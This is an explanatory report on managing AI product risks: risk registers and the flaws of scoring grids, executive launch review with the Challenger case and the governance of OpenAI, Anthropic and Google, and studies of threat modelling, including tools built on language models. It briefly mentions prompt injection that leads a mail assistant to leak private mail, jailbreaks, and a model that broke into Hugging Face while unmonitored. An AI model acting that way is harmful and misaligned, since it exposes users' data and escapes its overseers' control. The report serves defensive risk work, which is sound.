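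A bug bar also leaves out harm that nobody intended. The supplement to the bug bar by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) covers only deliberate attacks that would cause a security incident or require a fix. When the assistant sends a salary to the wrong Anna, no attacker is involved and no security control has failed. The mistake still goes into the register, where the company can rate it by what it would cost and whom it would hurt.

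Microsoft describes these classifications as a way to sort reported flaws, and says it always gives priority to fixing Important and Critical issues in its online services. That isn't a rule about releases, but a team could turn it into one by refusing to launch while any Critical flaw remains open. Perhaps the main advantage of such a rule over a numerical score is that it would be hard to argue with the night before a launch, when someone could lower a score from 10 to 9.

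### When the grid puts risks in the wrong order

The grid has a more basic problem than optimistic scoring. Suppose the team carefully estimates the likelihood and cost of two other findings. There is a 35 per cent chance in a year that one customer's notes will appear in another's reply, which would cost $900,000. There is a 45 per cent chance that automatic replies will run in a loop, which would cost $110,000 in computing charges and refunds.

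| Finding | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in another customer's reply | 35% (band 3) | $900,000 (band 3) | 3 × 3 = 9 | $315,000 |
| Automatic replies in a loop | 45% (band 4) | $110,000 (band 3) | 4 × 3 = 12 | $49,500 |

Expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss, and the expected loss from the mixed-up notes is more than six times that from the loop. Yet the grid ranks the loop first, so under the company's rules the loop blocks the launch, while the notes need only a signature. This happens because the two losses are at opposite ends of the same impact band and get the same impact score, while their likelihoods differ by ten percentage points and fall in different bands.

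The order of work depends on where the boundary between likelihood bands falls. In the UK toolkit, likelihood band 3 runs from 20 to 50 per cent, so both findings would fall into it and, with the company's impact bands, tie at 9. A tie is less misleading than the wrong order, but it still hides a sixfold difference.

Multiplying the band numbers can also give very different risks the same score, because the numbers are only labels. An event with a 90 per cent chance of costing $5,000 scores 5 × 1, and one with a 0.5 per cent chance of costing $20 million scores 1 × 5. Both score 5, but their expected losses are $4,500 and $100,000.

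These examples are not unusual. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed such grids mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can rate smaller risks higher than larger ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, about environmental damage from fuel leaks, in which a grid based on a US military standard reverses the order of two hazards. The 2021 paper came from a team developing a rival, fully quantitative tool, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

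Cox claims that a grid can be "worse than useless" when frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones tend to be large. Suppose a company calls any likelihood above 50 per cent high and any loss above $500,000 high. It rates a risk as medium if one of the two is high, and as low if neither is. A 35 per cent chance of losing $400,000 is then low, with an expected loss of $140,000. A 60 per cent chance of losing $150,000 is medium, with an expected loss of $90,000. A 10 per cent chance of losing $650,000 is also medium, with an expected loss of $65,000. The company would therefore rank the two smaller risks above the largest, and ordering the three at random would do better on average.

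This pattern is likely in an AI product's register. The mail assistant will often annoy its users in small ways but will rarely, if ever, leak thousands of mailboxes. But Cox's figure of 10 per cent applies to randomly selected pairs, and a real register may contain risks so far apart, such as a leak of customers' mail and a clumsy greeting, that any reasonable grid will separate them.

Cox also objected that the inputs are subjective, so two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. This can happen even when both follow the UK toolkit's instructions, because a team may either weight a risk's possible outcomes or use the highest impact. One team might rate the mail leak by a typical case, a single forwarded invoice, and another by the worst case, a stolen merger plan. The entry should state which case the rating describes.

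Quinn and colleagues list overconfidence and groupthink among the biases that affect such judgements. A team that has spent a year on the mail assistant may believe that its approval screen will stop most leaks. Asking people to write down their estimates before the meeting at least prevents the most senior person from setting everyone's estimate.

### Losses in money, with ranges

Organisations can instead estimate losses in money, without using bands. Quinn and colleagues prefer quantitative methods where the data allow them, partly because executives already compare other business risks in financial terms. They also say that organisations often estimate cybersecurity losses ad hoc, sometimes less rigorously than other risks.

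The expected loss alone isn't enough for a decision. A 35 per cent chance of losing $900,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $31.5 million have the same expected loss, $315,000, but a small company that could survive losing $900,000 might not survive losing $31.5 million. Quinn and colleagues therefore include a curve that shows the probability of losing more than any given amount. Their imaginary organisation has about a 38 per cent chance of losing at least $5 million in a year. Analysts can draw such a curve by running a simulation many thousands of times, each time picking a random value from the range for each uncertain figure and calculating the total loss.

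Critics of this approach fairly point out that a grid is quick and that precise figures can be false. A team can place thirteen findings in bands in an afternoon, while careful estimates for all of them might take weeks. Quinn and colleagues accept that descriptive ratings such as "low" and "high" are useful for a first assessment and for harms that are hard to measure, and that changing methods takes training and money.

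The mail leak shows how a figure can look more exact than it is. The 18 per cent in Whitlock's acceptance comes from two successes in 1,000 attempts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.7 per cent per email. With 100 hostile emails a year, the yearly chance of a leak could be anywhere from 2 to 51 per cent, a range that covers parts of three bands. The interval accounts only for chance in the test, and doesn't reflect that attackers may be cleverer than the testers or that the estimate of 100 emails a year may be wrong.

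The grid has the same problem. Anyone who puts the leak in band 3 is claiming a likelihood of between 10 and 40 per cent, with no more evidence than the person who wrote 18. A range at least shows the uncertainty. If a leak would cost between $150,000 and $900,000, the expected loss is between about $4,000 and $460,000 a year. An executive may find this range unhelpfully wide, but it reflects the evidence better than a score of 9.

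A wide range can also help the team decide what to do next. Suppose another safeguard would cost $30,000 a year and halve the chance of a leak. It would save about $230,000 a year at the top of the range and about $2,000 at the bottom. The team could send several thousand more test emails instead of arguing about whether the leak is a 9 or a 12, and the results would probably settle whether the safeguard is worth buying.

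Monetary scores measure the company's loss rather than the user's, and better data won't change that. If the assistant leaks messages a woman sent to her divorce lawyer, the company may pay her very little, or nothing if she never finds out. Her loss will look trivial in a register that counts only the company's costs. The entry should describe the harm to users separately, and the company should set a limit on that harm that doesn't depend on how much compensation it expects to pay.

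A practical compromise is to sort risks with the grid first, then estimate a range of financial losses for the few that are largest or close to the launch limit. The register should show both the grid score and the loss estimate for those risks. This is consistent with Cox's conclusion that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them.

### From the product's register to the company's

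Executives at a large company can't read every product's risk register, so someone has to combine them. NIST's companion report, *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025), covers this stage, and Quinn and colleagues summarise it. Risk officers group similar entries from different registers, reconcile their definitions and scales, identify which risks matter at the higher level and rank them. The most important form a short profile for senior leaders, perhaps a top ten.

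Scoring scales are hard to align across teams. If the mail team estimates likelihood over a year and the calendar team over the life of the product, their scores of 3 mean different things, so Quinn and colleagues recommend using a consistent period. They also separate the impact on finances, reputation and the organisation's ability to do its job. A leak that costs $200,000 might be a small financial loss for a large email provider but do very serious damage to its reputation.

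Combining the entries can reveal a risk that none of the product teams could see. Suppose the company has three products that read strangers' messages, each with an 18 per cent chance of a leak in a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.82³, or about 45 per cent. That puts the company's likelihood in band 4, although each product's is in band 3. The company can't work this out from the products' scores, because adding three 9s doesn't give a meaningful result.

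If all three products use the same model, the leaks probably aren't independent, because a newly published jailbreak might work on all of them in the same week. The chance of any leak would be closer to 18 per cent than 45, but a bad week could cost three times as much and exhaust the staff who respond to incidents. Quinn and colleagues recommend a separate entry for such combinations. In their example, a company with one entry for a website failure and another for a help desk failure may need a third for the day when both fail.

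The company should also use its register to pass information back down. If senior leaders decide they can't tolerate another leak, Marsh needs to know, because the risk Whitlock accepted in February may no longer be within the limit.

### What AI companies disclose about their registers

Very little public evidence shows whether AI companies keep registers like this one. Disclosures by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI describe some parts of one, such as catalogues of risks and written reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The conditions OpenAI attaches to its written justifications are much like the review trigger in the mail assistant's entry.

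Unlike a catalogue of what could go wrong with AI products in general, a risk register records who is dealing with a particular risk in a particular product, by when, and on what evidence. No leading AI company appears to have published a completed register entry, the number of risks it accepted at a launch, or how many of its acceptances have expired. They may well keep such records, since companies of their size usually have security teams and auditors who expect them, but this is an inference.

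A job advertisement that lists a risk register among the duties would suggest that the company has a register or wants one, but wouldn't show whether executives read it.

The UK government's toolkit for its departments provides a workbook for recording risks, scores and treatments. A department can use an existing register instead if people can see and update the risks, safeguards and owners. The Government Digital Service also encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it. This is guidance rather than a requirement, and it doesn't show how many departments follow it.

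AI companies have good reason not to publish their full registers, because a list of known weaknesses would help attackers. But a company could disclose totals, such as how many risks it accepted at each major launch, how many of those acceptances had expired without a new decision, and how often a risk in the register later became an incident. Outsiders could use these numbers to see whether the company still checked the register after launch, but not to attack the mail assistant.

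## How is executive review meant to catch what developers miss?

When Joan Whitlock accepted the risk of a mail leak, she knew less about the mail assistant than anyone on Helen Marsh's team. She had not designed the approval screen or written any of the hostile test emails. A company that asks her to review the launch assumes she can add something anyway. Some parts of that assumption are easier to defend than others.

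### Why involve executives at all?

Developers have usually spent months on a product and want to release it, which can affect the judgement of even honest people. The engineer who first rated the mail leak made a mistake that happened to favour a launch. If the mistake had blocked the launch, the engineer would probably have checked the arithmetic again.

Developers also see mainly their own part of the company. Marsh's team may plan to hand any leak to the six people who respond to incidents, without knowing that two other products launching that week depend on the same six. An executive who reviews all three launches can notice this and can also compare ratings. If the calendar team scored a smaller leak at 12 and Marsh's team scored a larger one at 9, at least one team is probably misusing the scale.

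A development team can't accept a risk on the company's behalf, because a leak would harm users and cost other departments money. Marsh can choose only between the fixes she can afford and a delay, but Whitlock can pay outside testers, move two engineers from another project or refuse the launch.

This argument is about authority, so it holds even if Whitlock finds no flaws herself. Someone who answers for the whole company should decide whether to expose 2,000 users to a known risk. The claim that executives catch what developers miss is much less certain.

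### What the gain depends on

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's launches in one year carry 100 serious risks and the developers miss 30 of them. A reviewer who finds half of the missed risks leaves 15 undetected, while one who reads only the developers' summary might find a tenth and leave 27.

If developers miss a share *m* of the risks and the reviewer finds a share *c* of those, the share that remains is *m* × (1 − *c*). Adding more executives doesn't help much if they all read the same summary. If three reviewers all found the same tenth of the 30 missed risks, 27 would remain. If each independently found a tenth, about 22 would remain (30 × 0.9³), which is still more than one well-informed reviewer would leave.

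A weak review can do harm, because developers may become less careful if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Suppose developers miss 30 per cent of problems without a review. If a reviewer finds only a tenth of what they miss, the company is worse off than with no review once the developers' miss rate rises to just over 33 per cent. If the reviewer finds half, the miss rate would have to pass 60 per cent.

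Nobody knows the real rates, since a company can't count the risks that everyone missed. But the difference between the two reviewers is probably large, because a summary by the developers contains only what they noticed and thought worth mentioning. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An executive who relied on the same estimate would have had no reason to ask for monitoring.

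Whitlock can get independent information without repeating the whole analysis. She can ask a tester, instead of Marsh, to describe the leaks and to name the tests that the team skipped for lack of time. She can also read a few register entries in full, with their evidence. If two of the thirteen are badly wrong, reading three at random gives her a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, and reading five gives her 64 per cent. She would still have to recognise the mistake, so bringing an engineer from another product would help.

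### The Challenger launch

The most closely studied case of senior reviewers approving a launch without knowing about a serious objection is that of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

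The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

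The Marshall managers considered the matter settled and did not report it to the senior officials who made the final decision. According to the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, those officials did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation, its engineers' continuing opposition or the recent problems with the joint. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

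It also described something very like a risk acceptance that is repeatedly renewed. In 1985 Marshall placed a launch constraint on the joint, a formal notice of a problem that had to be resolved before flight. The responsible manager then waived it for each flight that followed, including Challenger's last. NASA had no system that required every level of management to consider such waivers.

The Challenger commission's analysis of the temperature data suggests what an informed reviewer might have contributed. The people in the prelaunch conference compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and saw no clear pattern because some had been warm and some cold. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had shown damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below. A senior official could have asked about the undamaged flights without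 being a rocket engineer, though that question is easier to think of afterwards.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, gave a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). NASA's engineers first saw O-ring damage in 1981, and they had not expected any. They analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin to be safe, and flew again. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process, and each acceptance became a precedent for the next. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people who were following NASA's procedures gradually changed their idea of what was normal, without anyone having to break a rule or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

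If Vaughan is right, better reporting on the night before the launch might not have been enough. Senior officials had already heard about the O-rings, usually in summaries that presented the damage as an acceptable risk. The Rogers Commission's findings partly support her. The commission judged that a briefing on the seals given to NASA headquarters in August 1985 was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, yet the flights continued.

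If the commission was right, a company mainly needs to make sure that objections reach the top, but if Vaughan was right, it also needs reviewers who haven't spent years getting used to the problem. The two explanations are compatible, though the commission's seems to fit the final evening better and Vaughan's the five years before it. An AI company could get used to a problem in the same way, by accepting a 0.2 per cent leak rate for a small first release and then treating that rate as normal for a product that can also open users' bank accounts.

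The comparison has limits because a company can switch off the mail assistant within minutes, whereas nobody could recall the shuttle after its boosters had ignited. But the company can't retrieve mail that has already leaked or a model that outsiders have downloaded.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains who approves a model, which the company's November post on managing risk leaves vague. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides and accepts any residual risk.

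OpenAI specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster" a launch, and leadership may reject its advice or decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The group's influence therefore depends heavily on whether the chief executive wants to hear unwelcome advice.

OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight committee in September 2024 under Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee, along with the full board, would have authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Company leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases, so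 the committee gets part of its information from the people it oversees. The committee is also supposed to have regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams, who could correct an overly optimistic briefing if they can speak freely.

For the purposes of EU rules, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees severe risks, as OpenAI explains in its governance framework.

The Preparedness Framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. An engineer who ran a test can therefore compare what she found with what the decision-makers heard. If Thiokol's engineers had been able to see what reached NASA's top officials, they would have known that nobody had passed on their objection.

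Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer shared the final decisions about a model's capabilities and deployment. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It is built around Risk Reports, in which Anthropic sets out the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead.

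Some of these reports need approval from people outside management. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the February rewrite, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds when competitors already offer similar ones. The rule is well placed, because a company could justify almost any release by arguing that its rivals will do the same thing anyway.

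The Trust elects directors to Anthropic's board, and Anthropic has tried to insulate its members from any financial interest in the company. In April, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report, gave it the power to approve the reviewers and promised it regular briefings. Without the approval power, management could satisfy a request for outside review by choosing somebody sympathetic. On paper, the Trust now has better access to independent information than a body that can only question executives, although much depends on how often it uses its powers.

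Google publishes the least about who has the authority to make decisions. In its 2026 report, Google doesn't name the members of its Launch Review forum or say whether a more senior executive can overrule them. The company also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. The council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work). Google doesn't describe the council as approving product launches.

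### Can someone who answers for revenue judge the risk?

One of the main reasons for involving executives is that developers want to ship, but executives want to ship too and often have more money at stake. If a launch slips, an engineer may lose a bonus, while a chief executive may lose a market to a competitor. At OpenAI, the person who accepts the residual risk also answers for the company's income and appoints the people who advise on the risk. Whitlock has the same problem on a smaller scale if her targets include how many people use the mail assistant.

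The companies answer that someone whose interests differ from the developers' can intervene, such as OpenAI's board committee or Anthropic's Trust. Executives have also turned down opportunities themselves, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Soon after selling shares to the public, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, for its next generation from November 2026 to January 2027. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution and said that no safety incident had prompted it.

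These decisions show that a chief executive can put caution ahead of a schedule. They are weaker evidence that one would accept a large loss, and Anthropic's share price was up 8 per cent around the time of the announcement. Figures on how often leaders have launched against their safety advisers' recommendation would be more informative, but none of the three companies appears to publish them.

There is also a reasonable argument for leaving the decision with someone who cares about revenue. A reviewer who gets the blame for every incident, and no credit for a useful product, has little reason to approve anything. They might reject the mail assistant over a small remaining risk, even though it would have helped thousands of people. A reviewer with no control over budgets also can't fund the fix that would make the launch acceptable.

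A company can limit the conflict and still keep the executive in charge, for instance by requiring a second signature from its head of security on any risk that scores between 5 and 9. Whitlock would decide whether the assistant was worth its risks, but she couldn't release it alone. This would probably stop some good launches as well as bad ones. It would also work only if Whitlock couldn't cut the security head's budget or pay. An advisory group appointed by the chief executive has a similar lack of independence.

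### Finding the doubts that people keep to themselves

None of these powers helps if an engineer doesn't mention a doubt. A premortem is a short exercise for drawing out such doubts. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. Before a project goes ahead, the team members imagine that it has failed, and each writes down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading their reasons aloud.

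Marsh might tell her team, "It's August, and we've had to withdraw the assistant. What happened?" An engineer might feel disloyal saying that the approval screen doesn't work, but can write that users had stopped reading it by June, because criticism is part of the assignment. People write before they talk, so the most senior person can't steer the answers.

Popular accounts exaggerate the evidence for this. Klein wrote that research from 1989 had found a 30 per cent improvement in people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes. That study, *Back to the Future* by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or future and whether its outcome was certain. When the outcome was certain, people gave more reasons, and more of them were concrete occurrences. Placing the event in the past made little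 difference by itself. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether the reasons correctly predicted anything.

This suggests that before the launch, Marsh should say the assistant *has* failed rather than that it might. She can then expect a longer and more specific list of reasons, some of which will be wrong. In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. That may help a team that has convinced itself the product is ready, but lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean the team has found the right problem. A premortem takes perhaps an hour, so it is worth doing even though the evidence is modest.

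Executive review can't make up for a lack of independence, because everyone in the room may overlook the same risks. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies a model of risk management from other industries, especially banking, to AI companies. The people who build and run a product form the first line and manage its risks directly. Specialists in the second line advise them and challenge their work. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

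At the mail assistant's company, a second-line tester would write her own hostile emails instead of rerunning the team's. An auditor might take 20 risk acceptances from the past year and check how many had expired without a new decision, or compare what testers found with what executives read. He probably wouldn't test the assistant at all. In another 2023 paper, Schuett argued that leading AI companies need internal auditors because a board otherwise depends largely on management to tell it about the company's risks. He also suggested that whistleblowers could approach the audit team. But he acknowledged that there is limited evidence on how well these arrangements work, and an audit can easily end up only confirming that forms exist.

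Reporting lines matter a great deal in executive review. The Rogers Commission criticised NASA for placing safety offices at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center under the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. It also noted that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the conference on the night before the Challenger launch.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. Earlier involvement is an advantage, but the change also makes one executive responsible for both research and the staff who question it. OpenAI therefore needs independent scrutiny, such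 as from its board committee or the outside assessors named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

A simpler method is written dissent, in which any reviewer who disagrees with a launch writes a short statement to the decision-maker. The product team cannot edit the statement, and the decision-maker has to answer it before signing. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the company's new recommendation to launch, so another manager signed it. The document NASA received did not mention that the engineers still objected.

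For the mail assistant, a tester might write that volunteers approved most messages in under a second and that she would not launch until the company had tried a different screen. Whitlock could still disagree, but she would have to give a reason, and in August anyone could see who had been right. A nervous reviewer could abuse this method by objecting to every launch to avoid blame later, and executives would soon stop reading the objections. Asking each dissenter to name the evidence that would change their mind should discourage this.

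People also have to believe that objecting is safe. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company carries it out. But in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the board committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also denied having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

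OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

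The dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is right. A researcher who doesn't know exactly what her former colleagues did wrong can't be sure she isn't doing it too, especially if her work includes talking to outside assessors. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without discussing anyone's dismissal, and staff would then know what they could safely put in writing.

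## How many risks do human reviewers and automated tools find?

A company's own records can't show how many risks its reviewers miss. Researchers therefore list a system's threats first, have people or software analyse the system, and count how many of the listed threats appear in the analysis.

Studies usually report recall, the share of real threats that a team found, and precision, the share of reported threats that were real. For example, if the mail assistant has 40 real threats and a team reports 15, of which 12 are real, recall is 30 per cent (12 out of 40) and precision is 80 per cent (12 out of 15). Recall matters more for a launch review because a reviewer can delete a false threat from the register, but nobody can fix a real threat that is missing from it. Recall is also harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the real threats, which researchers can only approximate.

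### Students and city staff

Microsoft had used STRIDE for over a decade before anyone published a measurement of how well it works. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science applying STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers. The students worked in small teams from about 50 pages of documentation, without a threat modelling tool. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed a version with no security controls. In the third year, four teams analysed one with logins and permissions.

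The researchers decided which threats from the catalogue in a STRIDE reference book applied to the publishing system, then checked each student team's report for an example of each one. In the first two years, the average team found 21 real threats, missed 39 and reported five false ones. Precision, the share of reported threats that were real, averaged 81 per cent. Recall, the share of real threats that teams found, averaged 36 per cent. For the version of the system with logins and permissions, precision was 76 per cent and recall 31 per cent.

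The student teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed two, but also reported 15 false ones. Another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more. The students thought the method was fairly easy and didn't realise how many threats they were missing, and teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more. An executive who asks development teams whether their threat models are complete may therefore get the most confident answer from a team that has missed many threats.

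In the two categories with the most misses, Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. The teams seemed overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. This suggests that a second analysis by different people would find many of the threats that the first one missed. If two average teams missed threats independently, together they would miss 41 per cent (0.64²) instead of 64 per cent.

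The work is slow, however. Finding one real threat took an average of 33 minutes of a person's time, or more than an hour including documentation. At that rate, the mail assistant's thirteen findings would have taken about 14 hours to identify and document.

The participants were students, so experienced engineers might do better. But the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who, according to Shostack, had received at most two hours. The scoring also gave a trivial threat the same weight as a disastrous one, so a team with low recall might still have found the threats that mattered most.

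Even an incomplete analysis seems to have helped. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before they used STRIDE and again afterwards. At first, they all assumed that the system would check who its users were, although the assignment explicitly asked them to deal with this. After the analysis, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and encrypted connections. There were only four teams and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the system a second time.

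In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) taught threat modelling to 25 volunteers at New York City Cyber Command, more than a third of its staff. The method, Center of Gravity, came from military planning. Each person identifies the asset that everything else in their job depends on, works out what that asset needs to function, and asks who or what could take those things away.

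The training consisted of a one-hour class, in which the volunteers first analysed the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, and a one-hour individual session on their own work. The volunteers took an average of 37 minutes to produce a plan. They proposed 147 measures, and by their own estimate 33 per cent were new, 31 per cent improved on existing defences and the rest were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would probably address the threats, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. To check that the leaders were paying attention, the researchers included a plan from a fictitious participant, which both leaders rejected.

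Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 said they used ideas from the training in their daily work. Most of the others said they were too busy. Stevens and colleagues then examined the organisation's logs for the 120 days after the study. Staff had installed monitoring software on 1,331 previously unmonitored machines, and it detected 541 intrusion attempts. They had also added a second login step to 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges. One participant's suggestion led to a 24-hour trial in which outside researchers found three flaws in a public web server.

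These are practical benefits from about two hours of training per person. But the study had no comparison group, so the city might have installed the same software without threat modelling. The 541 attempts show that the machines needed monitoring, regardless of who suggested it. Nobody counted the threats that staff missed, so recall is unknown. Many of the measures, such as the second login step, were standard advice. Stevens and colleagues consider that important because the organisation had met its compliance standards without them.

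Neither study shows how well people find the risks of AI products. The publishing system contained no AI model, and the STRIDE catalogue had no entry for prompt injection. A threat missing from the catalogue counts as neither found nor missed, so a team could get a perfect score on the mail assistant without considering hostile emails.

The New York results depended on monitoring software that could recognise an intrusion. Such software may not recognise prompt injection against the mail assistant, so the same outcome measure could show no intrusions for 120 days while private mail was leaking. The recall for AI products could therefore be higher or lower than 36 per cent, and these two studies don't show which.

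### Tests on AI systems

Later researchers built methods specifically for AI. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a tool called ThreatFinderAI. The user draws a system with symbols for assets such as training data or a model, and the tool looks up the threats to each asset in catalogues that include MITRE's ATLAS.

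The test case was a platform for sharing medical data and training models on it. Four experts in security and data science had already identified 44 threats to the platform. Seven people with no stated knowledge of security then analysed it with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. Those four were two data scientists, a person who had studied software, and a pharmacist.

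This result is less impressive than it sounds because the tool's list of 96 threats already contained all 44 of the experts'. The participants only had to choose from the list, and someone who selected everything would also have had perfect recall. The paper doesn't report how many irrelevant threats the participants kept. The result is good evidence that a list helps beginners, which matters to a small company with no security staff, but it doesn't cover threats that aren't on the list.

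A case study in the same paper shows how a tool's filters can hide a threat. A law firm was considering a language model to draft letters of objection. An architect using ThreatFinderAI prioritised the confidentiality of customer data and narrowed the tool's suggestions to three threats: customer data leaking through the prompt, sensitive data appearing in the output, and theft from the existing customer database. Prompt injection was not among them, although the model would read case files from another company. The architect had set those files aside because they weren't critical to the firm.

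Language models can also write threat models. The simplest tests give a model a threat and ask which STRIDE category it belongs to. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this for threats to 5G mobile networks. The highest accuracy was 72 per cent, though companies have since released much stronger models. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) compares eight models in 52 configurations on a similar task. Models with extra training in the field did not consistently beat general ones, and the results also depended on whether a model always chose the most likely next word or chose partly at random.

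Finding threats matters more than sorting them, since a team can still fix prompt injection after putting it in the wrong category. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* ran a harder test, using three models on 24 descriptions of systems with 745 known threats in total. The models sped up the work, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's. They also suggested some plausible threats that were not among the 745. Strict scoring would count these as errors, even though some may be real threats that the list's writers missed.

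Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tried to avoid this problem by testing tools on two applications that programmers had deliberately built with known flaws. AzureGoat, which runs on Microsoft's cloud service, had seven flaws in the test. VulnBank, an imitation bank, had 63, including ten in its AI customer support. The researchers compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, with Microsoft's long-established threat modelling tool. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the lists of flaws. For each flaw, an expert then decided whether at least one threat in each tool's output described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

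| Application and information supplied to ThreMoLIA | Known flaws | ThreMoLIA found | Microsoft's tool found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, without extra documentation | 63 | 46 | 35 |
| VulnBank, with some project documentation | 63 | 54 | Not tested |
| VulnBank, with more documentation | 63 | 52 | Not tested |
| VulnBank, last two results combined | 63 | 58 | Not tested |

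At its best, ThreMoLIA found 65 of the 70 flaws (93 per cent), while Microsoft's tool found 39 (56 per cent). This is much higher than the students' recall, but the figures aren't comparable. The students had to find an example of every applicable threat in a catalogue, whereas one broadly worded threat from a tool, such as "an attacker manipulates the chatbot", might cover several flaws in VulnBank.

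The first automated analysis with documentation missed nine flaws. If the combined figure merges the two lists, the second analysis found four of those nine, or 44 per cent, compared with 83 per cent of all the flaws. Running the same model again is worthwhile, but the two analyses miss some of the same flaws, so an executive shouldn't count them as two independent reviewers.

ThreMoLIA found all ten flaws in the AI customer support system, while Microsoft's tool found none. The difference may come largely from their threat catalogues. ThreMoLIA had access to ATLAS and OWASP's list for language-model applications, but nobody gave Microsoft's tool an equivalent set of AI threats. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a language model is necessary to find threats to AI. A team that still uses an old tool should at least add current AI threats to it before relying on the results.

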